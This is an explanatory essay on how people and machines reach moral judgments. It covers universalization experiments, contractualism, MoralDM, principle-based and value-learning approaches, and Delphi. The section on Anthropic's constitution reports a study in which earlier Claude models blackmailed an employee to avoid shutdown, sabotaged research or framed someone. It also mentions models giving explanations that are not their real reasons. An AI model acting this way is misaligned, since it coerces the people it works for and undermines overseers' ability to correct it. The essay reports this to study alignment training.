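Here U(0) is how well things would go for everyone if nobody used the hook, and U(n) is how well they would go if all n interested people did. τ controls how much the difference between U(n) and U(0) matters, and β sets how readily people accept an act when that difference is zero. With τ = 3 and β = −1, the probability of "acceptable" is 73% if U(n) equals U(0), and 12% if U(n) is one unit lower.

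The results don't fit several rival explanations. The other holidaymakers' wishes affected participants' judgments, which wouldn't happen if people judged only what John's act would actually cause. The fate of the fish also mattered, although it wouldn't if people took the others' restraint as a sign that a norm existed. In another experiment, all the others again refrained, this time out of loyalty to traditional fishing. John's act was acceptable to 51% of participants when widespread use would destroy the fish and to 93% when it wouldn't.

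A version with a tour boat makes it less likely that people objected to John's taking advantage of everyone else's restraint. In it, John wants to use a new motor oil that would kill the fish if many boats used it, but his own business doesn't depend on fish. Even so, 71% accepted his using the oil when the fishermen weren't interested in it, and only 42% when they were. People could still think it unfair that John alone enjoys what the others give up. When Levine and colleagues asked why using the hook was wrong, 56% accepted unfairness as a good explanation, and 86% accepted the explanation that the outcome would be bad if everyone did it.

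To test the equation in detail, Levine and colleagues asked each participant about six different numbers of interested people. They excluded half of their 700 recruits, who had failed control questions. Of the rest, 55% always said that John's act was acceptable and 18% always said that it wasn't. Levine and colleagues fitted the equation only to the remaining 27%, whose answers mostly changed at the point where the fish would start to suffer. It fitted these people well, and even better when it used ordinary people's estimates of how much worse off everyone would be. So the equation describes how a sizeable minority judge this kind of case, and Levine and colleagues don't claim more than that.

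They found weaker signs of the same reasoning in children aged 4 to 11, who judged whether a boy could take a stone from a path for his collection. Most children who heard two versions of the story gave the same answer to both. Of the rest, 26 objected only when all the other children wanted stones too, and 11 objected only in the other version.

Unlike the learner in Nichols's account, someone who universalizes can reach a norm that nobody has told her about, such as "don't use the new hook". The facts she uses are how many people want to use the hook and what would happen to the fish. Levine and colleagues built the moral assumptions into their equation, which counts everybody's welfare and treats a permission as wrong for one person if it would be harmful for everyone to have it.

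Levine and colleagues also chose which description of the act to universalize. John is using a new hook, but he is also a man called John using a new hook on 17 July, and it would do no harm if every man called John used one that day. People usually see at once which description matters, but the researchers acknowledge that their model doesn't explain how.

### Imagined agreements

Universalization is close to contractualism, the theory that an act is permissible if it fits principles that the people concerned could agree to. *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a review of the psychology, groups universalization with "virtual bargaining", in which people imagine how a negotiation would turn out and act on that result without actually negotiating.

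*When rules are over-ruled* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) used this idea to explain when people think breaking a rule is acceptable. In the story, a rich stranger offers Hank money to do something to his neighbour's property, such as painting the neighbour's house blue for $1 million. The rule is to leave other people's property alone, but the neighbour might be delighted to have a blue house if he got a share of the money.

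The model's inputs are the size of the offer and the compensation people would want for the damage, which a separate group of 100 people estimated. As predicted, the 360 participants were more likely to accept the act when the offer was larger and the damage smaller. A theory that counts only total benefits predicts this too, so Levine and colleagues also asked how much Hank should pay his neighbour. They conclude that neither fixed rules nor outcomes alone can explain the answers. However, about 60% of participants rejected every request they read, as a strict property rule would imply.

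Levine and colleagues point out that their model explains a normative question, whether Hank may break the rule, in terms of a descriptive one, whether he and his neighbour would agree to it. This may be a good account of what some people do, but as an argument it needs the bridge premise that you may do to people what they would have agreed to. Someone might understandably reject that premise because, although the neighbour would probably take the money, Hank could go next door and ask.

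On this view, ordinary rules are shortcuts that give roughly the answer a fair negotiation would, without the time and effort. People go back to the imagined negotiation when a rule seems to fit badly. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) recommends this approach for AI systems. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) combines virtual bargaining with the philosopher Thomas Scanlon's test of whether anyone affected could reasonably reject a principle.

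### MoralDM

In *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making*, Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues (2008) presented MoralDM, an earlier program designed to reach a decision from a written story. They tested it on dilemmas from psychology experiments. In one, a convoy is taking food to a refugee camp during a famine. Diverting it to a second camp would save 1,000 people there, but 100 people in the first camp would die. Most participants in the original experiment would not divert it.

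MoralDM reaches the same answer as follows:

1. It translates a simplified English version of the story into formal logic, with some human help.
2. It scores each option by the lives saved and lost, which gives 900 for diverting the convoy and −900 for leaving it alone.
3. It checks the options against a stored list of "sacred values", which people refuse to trade off, and finds that diverting the convoy would cause deaths.
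4. Because a sacred value is involved, it becomes less sensitive to numbers and treats the two scores as roughly equal.
5. It then chooses the option that doesn't violate the sacred value, which is to do nothing.

(The formula in the paper doesn't actually give step 4. The two scores differ by 1,800, and even its loosest setting counts them as close only if they differ by 900 or less. The program presumably used some other version.)

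At the same time, MoralDM looks for earlier cases with a similar structure and copies their decisions. One such case involved moving road-safety money from an area where it would save 50 lives to another where it would save 200. The program had decided not to move the money, so by analogy it does not redirect the convoy.

In the first test MoralDM matched people's choices in all 8 scenarios, but Dehghani and colleagues used only scenarios in which people had preferred the option with the worse total. A program that always picked the worse total would also have scored 8 out of 8. In the second test MoralDM matched people in 11 of 12 scenarios, although Dehghani and colleagues had to translate 8 of them into logic by hand. The rules alone matched people in 8 scenarios and the analogies in 11.

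One of the cases that needed an analogy was about Israeli settlements. MoralDM had no rule saying that land could be a sacred value for Israelis, but it found the answer by comparing the case with one about a nature reserve. This is a modest example of a program reaching a verdict that its rules didn't supply. MoralDM still relied on human verdicts, because in the first test Dehghani and colleagues added a decision to its stock of past cases only if it matched people's choices.

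### Special machinery or general learning

MoralDM stores its rules as logical formulas. Many psychologists think people store rules in a similar way. In the nativist theory that Heyes criticizes, an inborn system detects the local norms, works out what they require and stores them in a kind of database.

Heyes objects that we know what a rule is when someone says it aloud or carves it in stone, but not what makes something in a person's head a rule. Assuming that it is a sentence presupposes the answer to a question that psychologists are supposed to be investigating. Heyes prefers to start from the behaviour of complying with norms, enforcing them and talking about them.

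Heyes argues that two kinds of process produce this behaviour. We inherit the automatic ones, such as learning from reward and punishment, but they serve many other purposes and other animals have them too. The explicit ones are specific to norms, but children build them through social interaction, from their abilities to reason and to understand other minds. Heyes calls the result a "cognitive gadget".

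Nichols agrees with Heyes that much of the learning is general, since the size principle also helps explain how children learn what words mean. But Nichols thinks that people do represent rules, and that reward and punishment alone can't account for moral judgment. Parents tell children what the rules are. May suggests that children learn both from what they're told and from reward and punishment. Parents say "don't lie", and children learn that white lies are allowed partly by noticing that nobody gets punished for them.

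People also seem to learn from experience how to approach moral problems. In the experiments in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, participants faced 13 dilemmas in which either following a moral rule or weighing costs and benefits tended to turn out well. At first, about half chose each approach. They changed their approach more when weighing costs and benefits was the successful one, perhaps because it is the same method in every dilemma, whereas each dilemma involved a different rule. This looks like ordinary learning from success and failure, but such learning requires people to recognize a success, so it can't be the source of all their values.

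The models don't settle the dispute between Heyes and the nativists. Nichols's learner begins with a narrow and a wide hypothesis, and Kleiman-Weiner's with six relationships. Either set could be innate, or the learner could have acquired it earlier by general learning, as Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues say of theirs.

### Predicting a judgment and making one

A model can match people's judgments without reproducing how they think. Partington and colleagues describe their account as a "computational-level" analysis, meaning that it specifies what a learner should conclude from the evidence but not how she reaches that conclusion. Someone who never calculated a probability, but had a vague sense that it was odd to see only Glerks in trouble, might give the same answers as the model.

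*A Bayesian perspective on observers' inference of group norms* (Duan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared a Bayesian model with a simpler one that only tracks how often a behaviour occurs. Participants watched cartoon characters and judged how likely it was that the characters' group had a norm of moving in straight lines. Participants grew more confident that it did as more characters moved that way, and both models predicted their answers.

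In a stricter test that allowed for differences between the experimental conditions, the estimated effect was 0.49 for the Bayesian model (95% interval −0.04 to 0.99) and 0.40 for the simpler one (−3.31 to 4.80). Duan and colleagues conclude that only the Bayesian model still worked. But its interval narrowly included zero, and the simpler model's interval was so wide that it was almost uninformative. This is weak evidence that people reason in a Bayesian way.

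The fishing experiments are better evidence about process, because Levine and colleagues chose cases in which the rival theories give different answers. But the equation only gives the probability that a participant will reach a normative conclusion, such as that John shouldn't use the hook. This is a descriptive statement about the participant, and a machine could calculate the probability perfectly without having any view about what John should do.

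To get a moral verdict from such a machine, its designers would have to add a bridge premise, for example that an act is wrong whenever most people would call it wrong.

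## Machines that are given moral principles

If a machine needs a bridge premise to get from facts to a verdict, the obvious solution is for people to write one and put it in. Researchers have tried several versions, ranging from formulas that only require the machine to check facts to ordinary prose descriptions of good conduct, whose implications the machine has to work out.

### Principles as formulas

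In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) want moral philosophy to supply the principles and observation to supply only the facts. They accept Singer's version of Hume's law and think a machine that simply imitates people commits the naturalistic fallacy in the loose, modern sense.

In their method, the machine's options take the form of "action plans", each of which pairs an action with the reasons that the agent thinks justify it. Their first example is a shoplifter, a, who sees watches on open display and takes one:

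C₁(a): a would like to have an item on display in a shop.

C₂(a): a can get away with stealing it.

A₁(a): a will steal it.

With ∧ for "and", the plan is:

C₁(a) ∧ C₂(a) ⇒ₐ A₁(a)

The arrow means only that a regards the reasons as justifying the theft, not that they entail it. The plan contains "an item" rather than "a watch" because a's reasons don't depend on the item being a watch.

The principle they apply comes from Kant, in a modified form. If certain reasons justify an action for me, they justify it for anyone else who has them. So I must be able to rationally believe that everyone with my reasons could do as I do, while my reasons still hold and I still act on them. For the shoplifter, this yields the following "test proposition", where Bₐ means "a can rationally believe that", P means "it is physically possible that" and ∀x means "for every agent x":

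BₐP(∀x(C₁(x) ∧ C₂(x) ⇒ₓ A₁(x)) ∧ C₁(a) ∧ C₂(a) ∧ A₁(a))

The verdict then takes four steps:

1. The plan is ethical only if the test proposition is true.
2. If everyone with these reasons stole, shops would tighten their security, and a could no longer get away with it.
3. So the test proposition is false.
4. So the plan is unethical.

Only the second step depends on observation. Kim and colleagues suggest asking shop owners how they would react if theft became widespread. Nobody has to ask them whether theft is wrong. The moral content is all in the first step, which is a bridge premise, so the argument is valid and Hume's law is safe. (What someone can "rationally" believe isn't a purely factual matter either, but people disagree much less about that than about right and wrong.)

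People's moral opinions can still matter in this method because they help predict what people will do. In some countries, drivers think it wrong to push into a stream of traffic without waiting for a gap, while in others they expect it and make room. A second principle requires the action with the greatest expected benefit to everyone affected, so a self-driving car should wait for a gap in countries where pushing in would surprise people and cause accidents. The duty to wait comes from this principle, though a survey of local opinion helps to establish that pushing in is dangerous there.

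The shoplifting test condemns the theft because the thief's method would stop working if everyone used it, not because the shop loses a watch. A thief who robbed only shopkeepers too trusting to ever buy a camera might therefore pass. Kim and colleagues require a plan to state the most general conditions that the agent takes as a justification, so the thief cannot add irrelevant details such as the date. But the shopkeeper's trust may really be one of his reasons, in which case another principle would have to rule out the theft.

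Their third principle, respect for autonomy, forbids a plan that the agent is bound to think incompatible with someone else's ethical plans, unless that person has given informed consent. Suppose a pedestrian dashes in front of a car with another driver close behind. If the car doesn't brake, it will hit the pedestrian, who surely has plans that require being alive. If it brakes, the driver behind may or may not crash into it. Kim and colleagues conclude that the car should brake, because only braking could be compatible with everyone's plans.

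That seems the right verdict, but the reasoning would be the same if the vehicle behind were a full bus and a crash were almost certain. The principle also seems to fail in the boxcar case. Flipping the switch is incompatible with the plans of the one man, and leaving it alone is incompatible with the plans of the five. If failing to act counts as it does in the braking case, both options are forbidden. The principle about benefits can't decide between them, because it compares an action only with alternatives that have passed the other tests.

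Kim and colleagues present their principles as necessary conditions for ethical conduct and don't claim that the list is complete. Their method can therefore show that a plan is wrong, but it can't by itself show that a plan is right. It recommends braking, for example, only because it rules out the alternative.

The paper describes a method, not a working machine. The part of a system that makes ethical decisions would have to consist of if–then rules, and the system could use machine learning only to estimate facts. People would supply nearly all of the "ought" and would still have to defend it. Kim and colleagues briefly explain why they find their principles reasonable but leave the full defence to other philosophers.

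### Principles induced from agreed cases

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Anderson, a philosopher, start from cases in which ethicists agree about what to do and use a computer program to look for a principle that fits those cases.

*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) discusses the Andersons' system GenEth. Ethicists rate how far each action in a case satisfies or violates certain duties, on a set scale, and say which action is preferable. GenEth then uses inductive logic programming, which searches for general rules that fit a set of examples, to produce a principle for balancing the duties when they conflict.

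Suppose a robot that brings patients their medicine has to decide whether to accept a refusal or tell a doctor. When a patient refuses a mild painkiller, ethicists might say that telling the doctor is 1 point better at preventing harm but 2 points worse at respecting the patient's choice, and that the robot should accept the refusal. When a patient refuses an antibiotic for a dangerous infection, they might say that telling the doctor is 4 points better at preventing harm and still 2 points worse at respecting the patient's choice, and that the robot should tell the doctor.

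A program could infer that the robot should tell the doctor whenever doing so scores at least 4 points higher on preventing harm. But a threshold of 2 points fits both cases equally well, and the two rules give different results for a medicine where the difference is 3 points. More cases would help to choose between them.

The program learns how to weigh the duties against each other, something the ethicists may never have put into words. People set everything else in advance, including the duties, the scores and the verdict on each training case. If nobody had listed privacy as a duty, the program wouldn't weigh it.

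The program starts from normative statements, such as "The robot should tell the doctor", and infers a general "ought" from particular ones. The inference is defeasible, but it doesn't cross Hume's gap. It would have to cross the gap only if the data were mere reports, such as "most ethicists prefer telling the doctor".

Kim and colleagues consider two ways to justify relying on the ethicists. The first is that experts' intuitions usually agree with valid moral principles. They object that we can't check this without already knowing the valid principles, and if we knew them, we could give them to the machine and leave out the experts. They also cite evidence that morally irrelevant details sway moral intuitions and that professional ethicists' intuitions are not very different from other people's.

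The other justification comes from the philosopher W. D. Ross, whom the Andersons follow. Ross thought the moral convictions of thoughtful, educated people are the data of ethics, much as observations are the data of science. Ross also held that moral properties are non-natural, and Kim and colleagues find such properties mysterious. They also ask what a designer should do when thoughtful experts disagree.

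The Andersons partly avoid that last problem by using only cases on which ethicists agree, although they then apply the result to cases on which there is no agreement. The objection about checking experts against principles seems weaker than it did at first, because Kim and colleagues' own method faces the reverse objection. The natural way to test a principle about autonomy is to see what it implies about braking cars and boxcars, and whether we can accept those implications.

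### Learned norms on a fixed base

A robot that will live among people also needs to know things it cannot derive from any principle, such as what to wear to a funeral. It has to learn these from others, who may also teach it things that are false or vile. The usual example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and was repeating their abuse within a day.

Olson (2022) argues in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* that a system that learns all its norms from data gets the right ones only by luck. The criticism covers Delphi, a language model trained on people's moral verdicts, and an earlier norm-learning model that Olson built with the computer scientist Ken Forbus. Olson proposes keeping the learning and adding a small set of moral axioms that the data can't change, such as one against harming others.

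The system would then try to trace each norm it learned back to an axiom, either directly or through another norm it had already traced. If a troll tells it that people ought to hate some ethnic group, the system can store this as evidence of what some people think should be done, but it shouldn't use it when asked what should be done, because hatred conflicts with an axiom. A rule about wearing a suit to meetings neither conflicts with an axiom nor follows from one, so the system accepts it as a local convention and drops it when local habits change.

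Olson also suggests a way to test such a system, adapted from the questions that psychologists ask children about what would be all right if the teacher allowed it:

1. Train the system on ordinary examples, such as "you should not hit others with a bat".
2. Ask which acts are permissible, and why.
3. Train it again on the same examples with the verdicts reversed, plus made-up exceptions, such as "you can harm others in a coffeeshop".
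4. Ask again.

A machine should change its answers about conventions but not its answers about morality. Olson thinks that a model trained on carefully chosen moral data and then released would fail, because later data could override what it had learned. Exposing a person to millions of bad examples would take years, but a machine could process them quickly.

This is a good test of whether a system can resist bad teaching, but a system with bad axioms would resist good teaching just as well. If a slaveholder had chosen the axioms and marked the answers, a machine that still defended slavery after abolitionists tried to teach it otherwise would get full marks. The test also requires someone to decide beforehand which rules are moral and which are conventional.

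Olson takes a version of this objection seriously, conceding that the axioms may rest on nothing better than "because God says we should", where God is whoever encodes them. Olson replies that very abstract axioms depend less on any one society. That probably helps, but someone still has to make the difficult decisions about how to apply them. Slaveholders could accept an axiom against harming persons and deny that it covered everyone. An axiom against harm also doesn't settle what to do about the boxcar, since somebody dies either way.

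Olson describes the axioms as norms that humans collectively agree upon but can't explain, which raises a further difficulty. If agreement is what makes an axiom correct, the system's foundation depends on a fact about people's opinions, which is what Olson wanted to avoid. If agreement is only a sign that an axiom is correct, we need a reason to trust it. Like the hybrid method, Olson's approach is a proposal, and Olson reports no results from a working system.

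### Training on a written statement of values

Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, has written a long document it calls Claude's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave and why. The company uses the document to produce training material rather than translating it into logic, and hopes that Claude will follow its principles in situations it doesn't mention.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works, using fictional dilemmas in which earlier Claude models had behaved badly. In one, a model working as an email assistant learns that an employee called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Other dilemmas tempted the model to sabotage a rival's research or frame someone for a crime.

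Without extra training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of trials across the three dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues then gave copies of it different kinds of extra training. The amounts of training are measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, in which the assistant resists temptation | 30 million | 15% |
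| Near-copies in which it also reasons about ethics | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Conversations in which it advises a user with a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The second row is surprising because the model improved only a little after training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant doing the right thing in almost the same situation. Kutasov and colleagues got the better examples in the third row by telling the model that wrote them to think carefully about rules, honesty and human oversight. They removed this instruction before training.

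The advice conversations look much less like the test. In them, the user faces the dilemma, for example because breaking a rule would achieve a reasonable goal, and the assistant only has to give advice. Claude drafted these conversations and then rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

A low score on the dilemmas could mean only that the model had learned to pass them, so Kutasov and colleagues also ran separate automated audits covering a wider range of misconduct. Training on the advice conversations improved the audit results, but training on near-copies of the dilemmas did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models whose training relied on other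 methods. Training on near-copies can therefore leave an auditor worse off, because it spoils a good test without making the model much better.

People who learn rules from examples similarly favor narrower rules that fit the examples, a tendency called the size principle. Ten thousand refusals to commit blackmail and sabotage fit "resist the temptation in stories like these" at least as well as "don't coerce or deceive people". Examples that give reasons, or that come from a wider range of situations, make the narrow reading less likely. This is only an analogy, since nobody has shown that these models weigh hypotheses in a Bayesian way.

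Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right works better than showing it the action alone. Their conclusion is reasonable, but rewriting an answer to fit the constitution may change its tone, detail and general quality as well as its reasons, and the experiments don't fully separate these changes. They say they don't completely understand why some of their methods work.

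In other experiments, they trained base models on invented documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well. Training on both cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and the constitution doesn't directly mention such dilemmas, so the models were not just recalling an answer. Models that remembered more of the constitution also tended to behave better, which suggests that they had learned to do more than recite it.

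Researchers got different answers when they asked a model what Claude thinks than when they asked what "you" think, even from Claude Opus 4.5. The gap resembles the one between a visitor's report that local people tip and the visitor's own opinion of tipping. A model may learn very accurately what Claude is supposed to value and still answer differently when asked about its own values.

Later evidence from the same company is less encouraging. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team studies what happens inside the models and has investigated cases in which Claude attacked real computer systems. The statement summarises experience rather than reporting an experiment. It is compatible with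 the May results, which showed that certain kinds of training carried over to certain tests, but it is a reason not to assume that a model that passes those tests will apply the constitution everywhere.

Lindsey also reports that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. In the May experiments, "reasoning" meant the explanation a model gives to the user. A model might learn to write admirable explanations that aren't its reasons for acting, and this will become harder to detect if it does more of its thinking without writing it out.

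### Whether a principle in prose is a hard-coded rule

Kim and colleagues' generalization principle is clearly a hard-coded rule. The program applies it as written, and anyone who knows the facts can calculate what it implies. Anthropic's staff also wrote the principles in its constitution in advance, so on a broad definition those are hard-coded rules too.

But no part of the trained model contains the constitution as a rule for the program to obey. After training, the model may follow the text closely, loosely or only in some contexts, which is why Kutasov and colleagues had to check whether the models had absorbed it. The designers also didn't write the verdicts on particular cases. In the advice conversations, even the examples of how to apply the constitution came from an earlier Claude model, so the new model learned that model's interpretation of the text humans had written.

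It seems that the designers supply the "ought" in general terms and the model works out much of how to apply it. This answers the worry that somebody would have to write a rule for every situation. It doesn't show that a machine can do without moral premises, since the constitution contains many of them.

The blackmail case shows how much depends on how a principle is applied. The model was instructed to serve American interests. Before the extra training, a model could reason that being shut down would prevent it from doing so, call blackmail "an ethical gray area" and threaten Kyle. After training on the advice conversations, a model with the same goal decided that it was meant to serve those interests "through legitimate means", and that it should accept the shutdown. The wording of the instruction did not determine which of the two readings was right.

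## Machines that learn values from human choices and verdicts

In value learning, a machine uses people's choices, ratings or statements to estimate what they value, and then acts on the estimate, so its designers don't have to write moral principles for it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known example.

In *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) accuse some of this work of deriving "ought" from "is". They call a method mimetic if it copies human behaviour or opinion, and anchored if it ties the machine to something valuable in itself, such as honesty. An anchored machine would be honest except in special cases, such as when a madman with a gun asks where your spouse is. A mimetic machine would be as honest as the average person, who cheats a little. Anyone defending its conduct as ethical would have to argue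 that not telling the truth is ethical because few people tell it, which is plainly invalid.

A machine can copy people without concluding anything, so copying isn't a fallacy in itself. Somebody commits the fallacy by saying that the machine acts rightly because it acts as people do. Kim and colleagues accept this when they discuss the Moral Machine, a website that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash and collected over 30 million responses. Researchers used the responses to estimate how much value people in a region put on saving, say, a young person rather than an old one. The estimates involve no fallacy as a summary of opinion, but a carmaker would commit one by programming them into its cars on the ground that local opinion made them right.

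The website's scenarios also left out race and ethnicity. If they had included them, the estimates might well have reflected people's prejudices. As Kim and colleagues point out, leaving them out was an ethical choice, and the designers made it without relying on the data.

The same thing happened less visibly with a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. On a crowded New York street, it might have learned to jostle. The researchers made some of the moral judgment themselves when they chose whom the wheelchair should watch.

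### "Machines ought to have our values"

The obvious repair is to add a bridge premise:

1. People value honesty.
2. Machines ought to have our values.
3. So machines ought to value honesty.

This argument is valid, as Kim and colleagues say, but they reject the second premise because people cheat and whole societies have practised slavery. They also call the premise self-defeating, because people don't want the values they observe in other people.

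This last objection succeeds if "our values" means whatever our behaviour displays. But the phrase could instead mean what we approve of. A woman who pads her expenses may disapprove of doing so, and a machine with her values would then share her disapproval without copying her behaviour. On this reading the premise doesn't defeat itself, but it may still be false, since many slaveholders approved of slavery as well as practising it.

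Designers can keep bad examples out of the training data. Kim and colleagues reply that the machine's norms then come from the trainers' principles, and that the trainers should state and defend those principles. This demand is fair, but it can be hard to meet, as the trolley cases showed.

The more sensible reading also requires the machine to work out which of a person's actions express her values and which are lapses.

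### The lifeguard who might want people to drown

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't settle this. They describe a person with two components. A reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a score for how much she values it. A planner, p, turns those scores into behaviour, and includes all her skill, biases and mistakes. Her policy, π, is what she does in every situation. A planner and a reward function fit her if together they produce her policy:

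p(R) = π

Suppose a lifeguard swims out whenever she sees someone drowning. Here are two sets of scores she might have:

| Action | If she wants people to live | If she wants people to drown |
|---|---|---|
| Swim out | 1 | −1 |
| Stay in her chair | −1 | 1 |

If she wants people to live and is good at getting what she wants, she picks the action with the highest score and swims out. She would also swim out if she wanted people to drown but was so bad at getting what she wanted that she picked the action with the lowest score.

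This works for anyone. For any planner p, define a reversed planner −p, which does with each reward function what p would do with its opposite. Reversing both components then changes nothing:

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already knows what the lifeguard would do in every situation, so watching her for longer doesn't help. We could ask her what she wants, but her answer is just more behaviour. If she says "I want to save them", then on the perverse account she was trying to say the opposite and failed at that too.

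Nobody would believe this about a lifeguard, but Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simpler explanations, gives us little reason to reject it under Armstrong and Mindermann's measure of simplicity. They use the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function. The perverse account is about as simple as the sensible one because it adds little more than two minus signs.

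Some absurd accounts are probably simpler still. One is that the lifeguard wants nothing, and her planner produces the same actions whatever she wants. Another is that she values doing exactly what she does, so every action she takes scores 1 and every other action scores 0. These accounts need hardly any information beyond a description of her behaviour. The sensible account also has to specify her mistakes. If she swims straight into a dangerous current, it has to include the fact that this was an error and how bad it was, which her movements alone don't show.

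Mistakes are hard to specify in general. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the bias seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a buyer's values would have to include how much of each offer came from the bias.

The result about absurd accounts depends on using a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible account is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with arguments, that the sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones. They can't prove this without an exact definition of "sensible", and finding one would nearly solve the problem. But the lifeguard's reversed account shows, without relying on this conjecture, that simplicity doesn't single out the right values.

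The two accounts predict exactly the same behaviour, but a machine that was supposed to help her would throw the drowning man a rope if it used one set of scores and hold him under if it used the other.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns the gap between behaviour and values. They call it an instance of Hume's problem, but Hume's law concerns a different gap, between facts, including facts about what people value, and what anyone ought to do. What the lifeguard wants is a fact about her, though her behaviour alone doesn't reveal it. Even if a machine learned this fact, it would still need a bridge premise to conclude that it ought to help her get what she wants.

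### Normative assumptions

People can distinguish one another's aims from their mistakes, and they often agree on which is which. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation and that go beyond a preference for simplicity. They call these "normative assumptions" because they concern which aims people are likely to have and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

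Most value learning relies on one such assumption, that people usually choose what they value more, with some random errors. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the standard formula, in which the probability of a choice c rises with its expected value to the person, U(c):

P(c) ∝ e^(βU(c))

The number β measures how reliably she chooses what she values. If β is 1, a lifeguard with the scores in the table who wants people to live swims out 88% of the time, and one who wants them to drown does so 12% of the time. If we start with even odds, then after three rescues the odds are about 400 to 1 that she wants people to live. But if we set β to −1, the same three rescues give odds of about 400 to 1 that she wants them to drown. The conclusion that she wants people to live therefore depends on assuming that β is positive.

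That assumption is hard to object to, but the formula treats mistakes as random. Suppose a man smokes every day and wishes he didn't. Under the formula, each cigarette counts as further evidence that he prefers smoking, and that conclusion soon becomes certain.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a better assumption, resource rationality, which means that people make good use of limited time and brainpower. Habits, for instance, save the effort of planning. A machine that assumed this would give more weight to what the smoker decided after long thought than to what he did automatically. They think this may avoid the problem that the theorem raises. If so, it is because resource rationality is itself a normative assumption, which we need according to the theorem. But Armstrong and Mindermann thought that explaining people's biases this way would be extremely difficult in practice, and that the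 attempt would treat our goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

Someone must also decide whose assumptions to use. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

These disagreements matter most when a machine can change what people do. If a program shows someone manipulative advertisements and she buys the product, it may conclude that she likes the product, but her behaviour is also consistent with the advertisements having overridden her judgment. The same ambiguity would arise if a machine used drugs or brain surgery. Armstrong and Mindermann add that a machine designed to satisfy an irrational person's preferences would have a reason to take control away from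 her, because she satisfies them badly herself.

### Delphi

Teaching a machine from people's moral verdicts seems more promising than teaching it from their choices, because someone who says "I shouldn't have done that" tells us which of her actions was a lapse. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, the University of Washington and York University presented the best-known attempt, Delphi, in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021).

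Delphi is a language model with 11 billion parameters. Jiang and colleagues built it by taking Unicorn, a model for answering common-sense questions, and training it further on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations. A user types in a situation and Delphi returns a short verdict. For example, it labels killing a bear "wrong", killing a bear to save a child "okay", and killing a bear to please a child "wrong".

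The team put Delphi online in October 2021, and the public eventually sent it more than four million queries. The headline of Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reflects the early enthusiasm, but the article also reports that Delphi struggled with unlawful acts, such as running a red light because you are in a hurry. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors easily got it to make racist, sexist and pro-genocidal pronouncements. Delphi also judged that spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children was okay but that spending $15 billion was wasteful. The site added a disclaimer within days, and soon afterwards users had to accept terms and conditions before asking anything.

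Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, published a fuller account in a journal. On examples that Delphi hadn't seen in training, it matched the annotators' verdicts 92.8% of the time:

| Model | Agreement with annotators |
|---|---|
| Delphi | 92.8% |
| GPT-3, with sample answers | 82.8% |
| GPT-4 | 79.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.4% |
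| GPT-3 | 60.2% |

Delphi's lead over the GPT models is weak evidence for Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that language models need explicit moral teaching. GPT-3 scored more than 20 points higher when its instructions included sample answers, and it then outscored the much stronger GPT-4, which was given none. So part of Delphi's lead probably came from learning how these annotators label things. Delphi reached 86.9% after training on only a thousandth of the data. GPT-4 was also nearly two years old when the article appeared, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models.

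Delphi handled added context fairly well. The researchers wrote 259 situations of varying complexity, and whenever a new detail changed people's judgment, Delphi's changed in the same direction. Its accuracy on other cultures' customs was uneven. It correctly labeled kissing someone's cheek in greeting as normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but it also labeled eating with your left hand as normal in India, where people consider it unclean. The annotators were mostly educated white Americans.

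The test for social bias bears most directly on the difference between "is" and "ought". Jiang and colleagues combined 38 statements of rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 kinds of people to make sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers contradicted 1.3% of these sentences, most often those about poor or homeless people. When the researchers changed the wording to "should have the right", the share fell to 0.2%.

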